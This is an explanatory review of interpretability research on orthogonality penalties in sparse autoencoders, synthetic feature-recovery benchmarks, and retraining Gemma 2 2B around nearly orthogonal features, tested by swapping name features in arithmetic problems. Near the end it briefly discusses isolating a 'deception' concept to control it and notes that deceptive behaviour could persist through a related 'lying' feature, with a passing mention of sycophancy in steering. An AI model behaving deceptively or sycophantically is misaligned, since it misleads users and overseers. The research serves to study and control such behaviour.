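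This SAE also has an orthogonality penalty, but it applies only to the general features and compares their read directions with their write directions. If the rows of E are the encoder's read directions and the columns of D are the write directions, the penalty is proportional to the size of ED with its diagonal set to zero. It is zero when writing one feature does not affect the reading of any other, as with the dual basis for the emails. The limit behind the Welch bound also applies here, because ED has rank at most n. If every diagonal entry of ED is 1, the mean squared off-diagonal entry has the same minimum as before, even though the read and write directions can differ.

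The hierarchical SAE reconstructed Gemma's activations better than an ordinary SAE and had less absorption. It also shared more features between translations of the same sentence. When Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features for English and French versions, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, versus 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. These gains are mostly due to the hierarchical structure. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty made the features easier to combine, though it did reduce the number that never fired.

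In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange all the features in a tree and let a child fire only when its parent does. They found that this rule alone is not enough. One parent feature responded to words about time, such as "today", but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for those political words looked like its child.

They add the condition that the directions of both parent and child must align with the true direction of the child's concept. Orthogonal features can meet this condition. In the dog example, the "animal" feature and the refinement are perpendicular, yet they have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the full "dog" vector.

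Cao and colleagues tested the condition in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. For each supposed child, they trained a linear classifier to detect its concept. They counted a parent-child pair as genuine only if both features were among the five most similar to the classifier's weights. Tree SAE had substantially more genuine pairs than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and ordinary SAEs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether related features stay related, but it did not include OrtSAE. Tree SAE also reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka, but it had many dead features.

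*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time. The SAE picks the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains. Each step therefore explains something perpendicular to the feature just chosen. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality. It keeps different levels of a hierarchy apart but allows features on the same level to overlap, so "corgi" and "greyhound" could stay close.

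However, the best match is not always the parent feature. If the SAE has features for "animal" and for the full "dog" vector, a dog's activations match "dog" perfectly. Absorption then occurs again, because the SAE picks "dog" first and never uses "animal". This may be why Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best among the SAEs they tested but had more absorption than an ordinary SAE.

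### Tests with known features

Artificial data can settle some of these questions because the researchers know the true features. For a sanity check, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features are correct. The tests did not include OrtSAE, and the artificial features were independent of one another.

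*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a child is active only if its parent is, and many features are correlated. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, detecting them with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained with the true labels. Matching-pursuit SAEs again had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. With the features crowded into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but found the true features less accurately, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between features.

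They did not test OrtSAE either, and their data could not show whether it erases relations between concepts. They generated the true directions at random and then made them more orthogonal, so the directions of a parent concept and its child are no closer than any other pair. This matches the case where the child's direction is only a refinement, and a penalty on similarity would push the SAE towards the true directions.

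A fairer test would include true directions that overlap because they share a component. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) generated such data, with 16 directions in eight dimensions, but to study a different question. In the most strongly related set, the shared component made up 70% of each direction's squared length before rescaling. The usual recovery score is hard to interpret on such data, because a single learned direction can be close to several true ones. A test of a similarity penalty would therefore need to check both each learned feature's direction and whether it fires on the right inputs.

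## Retraining a language model around nearly orthogonal features

OrtSAE and similar sparse autoencoders describe a fixed language model, so their features may not be the ones the model uses. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, retrain the model as well. They insert an autoencoder with nearly orthogonal features into the middle of the network, so that everything the later layers receive passes through it. The retrained model has to use these features, but it may organise its concepts differently from the original.

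### Independent mechanisms and the interference bound

The method draws on the principle that separate causal mechanisms generate data, and that changing one neither alters the others nor reveals anything about them. This is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. For example, replacing a car's radio should not change how its brakes work. Similarly, changing a character's name in an arithmetic problem should not change how a language model does the arithmetic.

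The principle is about mechanisms, so it does not by itself require orthogonal vectors. The link comes from a linear argument. Suppose the activations are a sum of feature directions f_j, and someone adds α f_l to strengthen feature l. The dot product of the activations with another direction f_j then changes by

α (f_j · f_l),

which is zero only if the two directions are orthogonal. Miller and colleagues prove that the error of an intervention is at most a baseline term plus a term that grows with the mean squared overlap between features. The theorem relies on linear assumptions: an intervention adds a multiple of a direction, and its effects on other features are linear too. Reducing the overlap lowers the limit on the error, but the error itself may be well below the limit in either case.

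As with OrtSAE, the overlap cannot fall to zero, because the autoencoder has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. The argument is also based on reading each feature along its own write direction, but the autoencoder's encoder and the model's later layers can read it along different directions.

Miller and colleagues also say that the penalty makes the features identifiable, meaning that only one combination of features can produce given activations. They cite a classical result that guarantees this for combinations of up to K features if

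K < ½ (1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two features. Their autoencoder uses 20 features at a time, so μ would have to be below 1/39, or 0.026. Among this many random directions, the average cosine between nearest neighbours is already about 0.09, which would guarantee uniqueness for at most six features. The combinations that occur in real text might still be unique, but this theorem is unlikely to establish it.

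### Fitting the model to the dictionary

The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and a ready-made autoencoder for layer 12. Training has two steps:

1. **Retrain the autoencoder** on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 mathematics questions with worked answers. The loss is ‖x̂ − x‖²/‖x‖² + λ Σ (f_i · f_j)², where the sum runs over pairs of features. To save time, each training step computes the penalty for only 1,024 randomly chosen features, so any given pair comes up about once in 4,096 steps.
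2. **Retrain the model around it.** The feature directions now stay fixed. The language model and the autoencoder's encoder adapt to them by learning to predict the next token of the same data. This step uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to each weight matrix.

Miller and colleagues trained four models, with penalties of λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Overlap fell as λ rose, while accuracy on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, did not change significantly.

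This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, but not the effect of forcing everything through 20 features per token. A preliminary experiment on Wikipedia text, reported in an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the second can do a lot of harm. The model with the autoencoder predicted the next token about as well as a model without one, but the text it generated was often factually wrong, a problem the other model did not have. Miller and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia contains more concepts than the autoencoder has features.

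The model with the strictest penalty also used only about two-thirds as many features as the model with no penalty. Miller and colleagues suggest that orthogonal directions cover the space more efficiently, so the model needs fewer features. They accept, however, that some features may have died because of how training went.

### Swapping Jerry for Aquaman

To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that each represent a male first name, and chose 30 GSM8K problems about a man or boy. They put each name into each problem and swapped its feature for each of the other 11, which gives 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. Wherever the name appeared, they set its feature to zero and the new name's feature to 200. Ideally, the model would use the new name throughout and still get the right answer.

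In one problem, Jerry writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. When the researchers replaced the "Jerry" feature with one that fires on "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still gave the correct answer, 624. A language model had described the "aqua" feature as being about aquarium capacity or fish populations, but it also fires on "aquafaba", the liquid from cooked chickpeas, so it probably represents the letters "aqua".

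With the strictest penalty, the right name appeared in 74.9% of cases, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems was similar.

This result shows only that the intended change happened more often. Two further measures test whether other things changed less. Text overlap (ROUGE-L recall) is the share of a reference text's words that reappear in the same order. Feature divergence (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the pattern of active features shifts. A well-isolated swap has high overlap and low divergence. The table also includes smaller experiments with five animals, such as "dog" and "goat", and five locations, such as "park" and "library".

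| Concept swapped | New word appears: no penalty | New word appears: strictest | Text overlap: no penalty | Text overlap: strictest | Feature divergence: no penalty | Feature divergence: strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 62.2% | 74.9% | .763 | .773 | .222 | .214 |
| Animals | 90.6% | 93.4% | .761 | .819 | .259 | .246 |
| Locations | 60.0% | 56.4% | .898 | .894 | .236 | .182 |

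For names, both interference measures improved only slightly at the strictest penalty and were worse at the two milder penalties than with no penalty. Interference therefore did not fall steadily as the features became more orthogonal. The clear gain for animals was in text overlap, and for locations in feature divergence.

The new location appeared slightly less often with the penalty, but the difference was only five replies out of 140. Miller and colleagues point out that a solution often has no reason to mention where the problem takes place. A low score on this measure can therefore mean that the model left the location out, even if the swap worked.

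On the 16 animal problems, accuracy was 62.8% without a penalty and 72.5% with the strictest one. The gap was even wider, 60.0% to 78.4%, when the new feature was set to only 10, so the penalised model was probably just better at these problems, whatever the strength of the intervention.

The strength also affects how often the new animal appears. At a value of 10, it appeared more often without the penalty (65.3% versus 48.7%), and at 500 it appeared more often with it (67.8% versus 54.4%). At each model's best value, the rates were almost equal, at 92.2% and 93.8%. One would expect this pattern if the same value gave the penalised model a weaker push. That could happen because the penalty uses dot products, which training can reduce by shortening the directions as well as by turning them apart, unless their lengths are fixed. For names, 200 worked best in all four models, so this explanation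 is less likely there, although the values tested were far apart.

Miller and colleagues found some support for the main result when they repeated the name swaps in Llama 3.2 1B, with a smaller autoencoder placed three-quarters of the way through the network. The new name again appeared more often as the penalty increased. In every version, the old name sometimes remained, but significantly less often with the two strictest penalties. Accuracy was somewhat lower with the stricter penalties, though the difference was within the uncertainty.

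This replication matters because Gemma was trained only once with each penalty, and the reported confidence intervals do not cover variation between runs. The 3,960 cases also reuse the same 30 problems, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,960 separate problems would.

The bigger limitation is that the task swaps a character's name, which has no effect on how many pages he writes. A model can therefore keep the right answer even if its features for numbers and operations are badly entangled with each other. Replacing "twice" with "three times" would be a harder test, because the model would have to change the answer by the right amount while keeping the names and other quantities the same.

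### Less redundancy or lost kinship?

The earlier version of the paper also examined what the features represent. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short explanation of each feature from 20 pieces of text that activated it. To check each explanation, the same model picked which of five new pieces of text matched it. It was right about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the penalty did not significantly change this accuracy.

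Miller and colleagues then converted 1,000 explanations per model into sentence embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs. Stricter penalties gave significantly lower averages, which they interpret as a sign that the features represent more distinct concepts.

Making features nearly orthogonal could be good or bad. If an autoencoder has three features for "a price in dollars", merging them removes redundancy. But if it has one feature for "a price in dollars" and another for "a discount", making their meanings more distinct may remove a useful relation between them.

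The average fell by at most about 0.02, from roughly 0.60 to 0.58, but removing duplicates would explain little of even that drop. Each explanation is compared with 999 others, so replacing one exact duplicate (cosine 1) with a typical explanation (cosine about 0.59) would lower that feature's average by only 0.0004. Every feature would need to lose about 24 duplicates to lower the overall average by 0.01. A broad shift in which features are active, or in how Llama described them, seems a more likely cause.

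An average over half a million pairs, most of them unrelated, cannot show whether related concepts stayed related. As with OrtSAE, finding out would require checking whether the features for related concepts, such as two operations or two units of money, still fire together.

### Perpendicular directions can interact in later layers

Two features can sometimes change independently even if their directions are not orthogonal, as the dual read directions in the email example showed. This contradicts a common view, expressed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that independent change requires orthogonality. Orthogonality also doesn't guarantee independent change, because later layers are nonlinear.

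Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a simple example. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, then

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can therefore compute "x1 and x2".

Suppose x1 records whether an email is formal and x2 whether it is polite, and the model stores them along perpendicular directions e1 and e2. A neuron in the next layer takes both as input and fires only for emails that are both formal and polite. Adding e1 to the model's activations for an informal, impolite email changes x1 from 0 to 1 but leaves the neuron at 0. Adding e1 for an informal, polite email changes the neuron from 0 to 1. The effect of steering formality thus depends on politeness, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

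Steering too hard causes a different problem. Adding 2e1 to the informal, impolite email makes x1 equal to 2, so the neuron outputs ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1. Later layers then receive the signal for "formal and polite", although the politeness coordinate is still 0.

Such interactions may be common. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents "x1 and x2" for every pair of features, with small error, as long as few features are active at once. For this kind of reason, Shi and colleagues treat storing features and computing new ones as separate problems. An orthogonality penalty affects how a layer stores its features but does not stop the next layer from combining them.

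Preventing features from interacting is not always desirable. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives the example that "surprise" suggests joy when paired with "birthday" but anxiety when paired with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an autoencoder on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict what the autoencoder had missed from combinations of its features. Changing one of the resulting "integration features" affected emotional and neutral words differently depending on whether the words were formal (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because Claflin chose the feature for its strong response to emotion and formality, and because the nonlinear part of the second network accounted for only 4.5% of that network's correction.

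Claflin argues that overlapping directions may encode such relations between concepts instead of being mere interference. The experiment supports the claim that concepts combine non-additively. But the ReLU example shows that concepts can combine this way even when their directions are perpendicular, so the experiment doesn't establish that the overlap encodes the combination.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a further difficulty with steering several traits at once when each trait has its own vector at a different layer. Researchers estimate the vectors from an unsteered model, so once the first vector has changed the activations, the vectors for later layers may no longer match their traits.

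*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) orthogonalises the vectors within one layer and finds that this does not eliminate interference. For example, hardly any of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, and orthogonalising the vectors does not change that. The new warmth vector therefore points towards warmth without sycophancy, a combination for which there is little evidence of how the model behaves.

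### Separating one concept from the rest

Miller and colleagues' penalty applies to every pair of features. Someone who only wants to control one concept, such as deception, might instead separate that concept and leave the others as they are. Selective orthogonalisation by noise injection is a method for this, but it has so far been tested only in toy models like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

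The method fine-tunes a trained network without changing the training loss, but adds random noise along the target concept's direction. The amount of noise depends on the cosine between that direction and the activations for the current input. It is zero if the two are perpendicular or point exactly the same way, and large if they overlap strongly without matching. Features that partly overlap with the target therefore become noisy, and the network can reconstruct them better by turning them away from the target.

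In the smallest test, five features formed a pentagon in two dimensions. After fine-tuning, two of the four non-target features had disappeared, and the target feature was perpendicular to the two that remained. No more than two could remain because only one line in a plane is perpendicular to the target, and it has room for only two features, pointing in opposite directions.

Reserving a direction should do much less harm in a wide layer. Setting aside one of 2,304 dimensions leaves 2,303 for everything else, and the other features can keep nearly the same angles to one another. The method also worked in larger toy models with up to 1,600 features, where error increased little.

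However, the method failed when more than about one feature was active per input on average. If the target and an unrelated feature are perpendicular and equally active, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the target, so the method adds noise even though there is no overlap to remove. With enough such inputs, the target feature collapses. Miller and colleagues' model has 20 active features per token, so the method would probably need a better way to detect overlap before it could work in a language model.

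Separating one concept from the others also leaves open which of its relations to keep. The method would push "deception" away from "lying" as well as from unrelated concepts such as "birthday", where separation seems harmless. If the model then used "lying" to represent most of what the two concepts share, removing "deception" could leave much of the deceptive behaviour in place.
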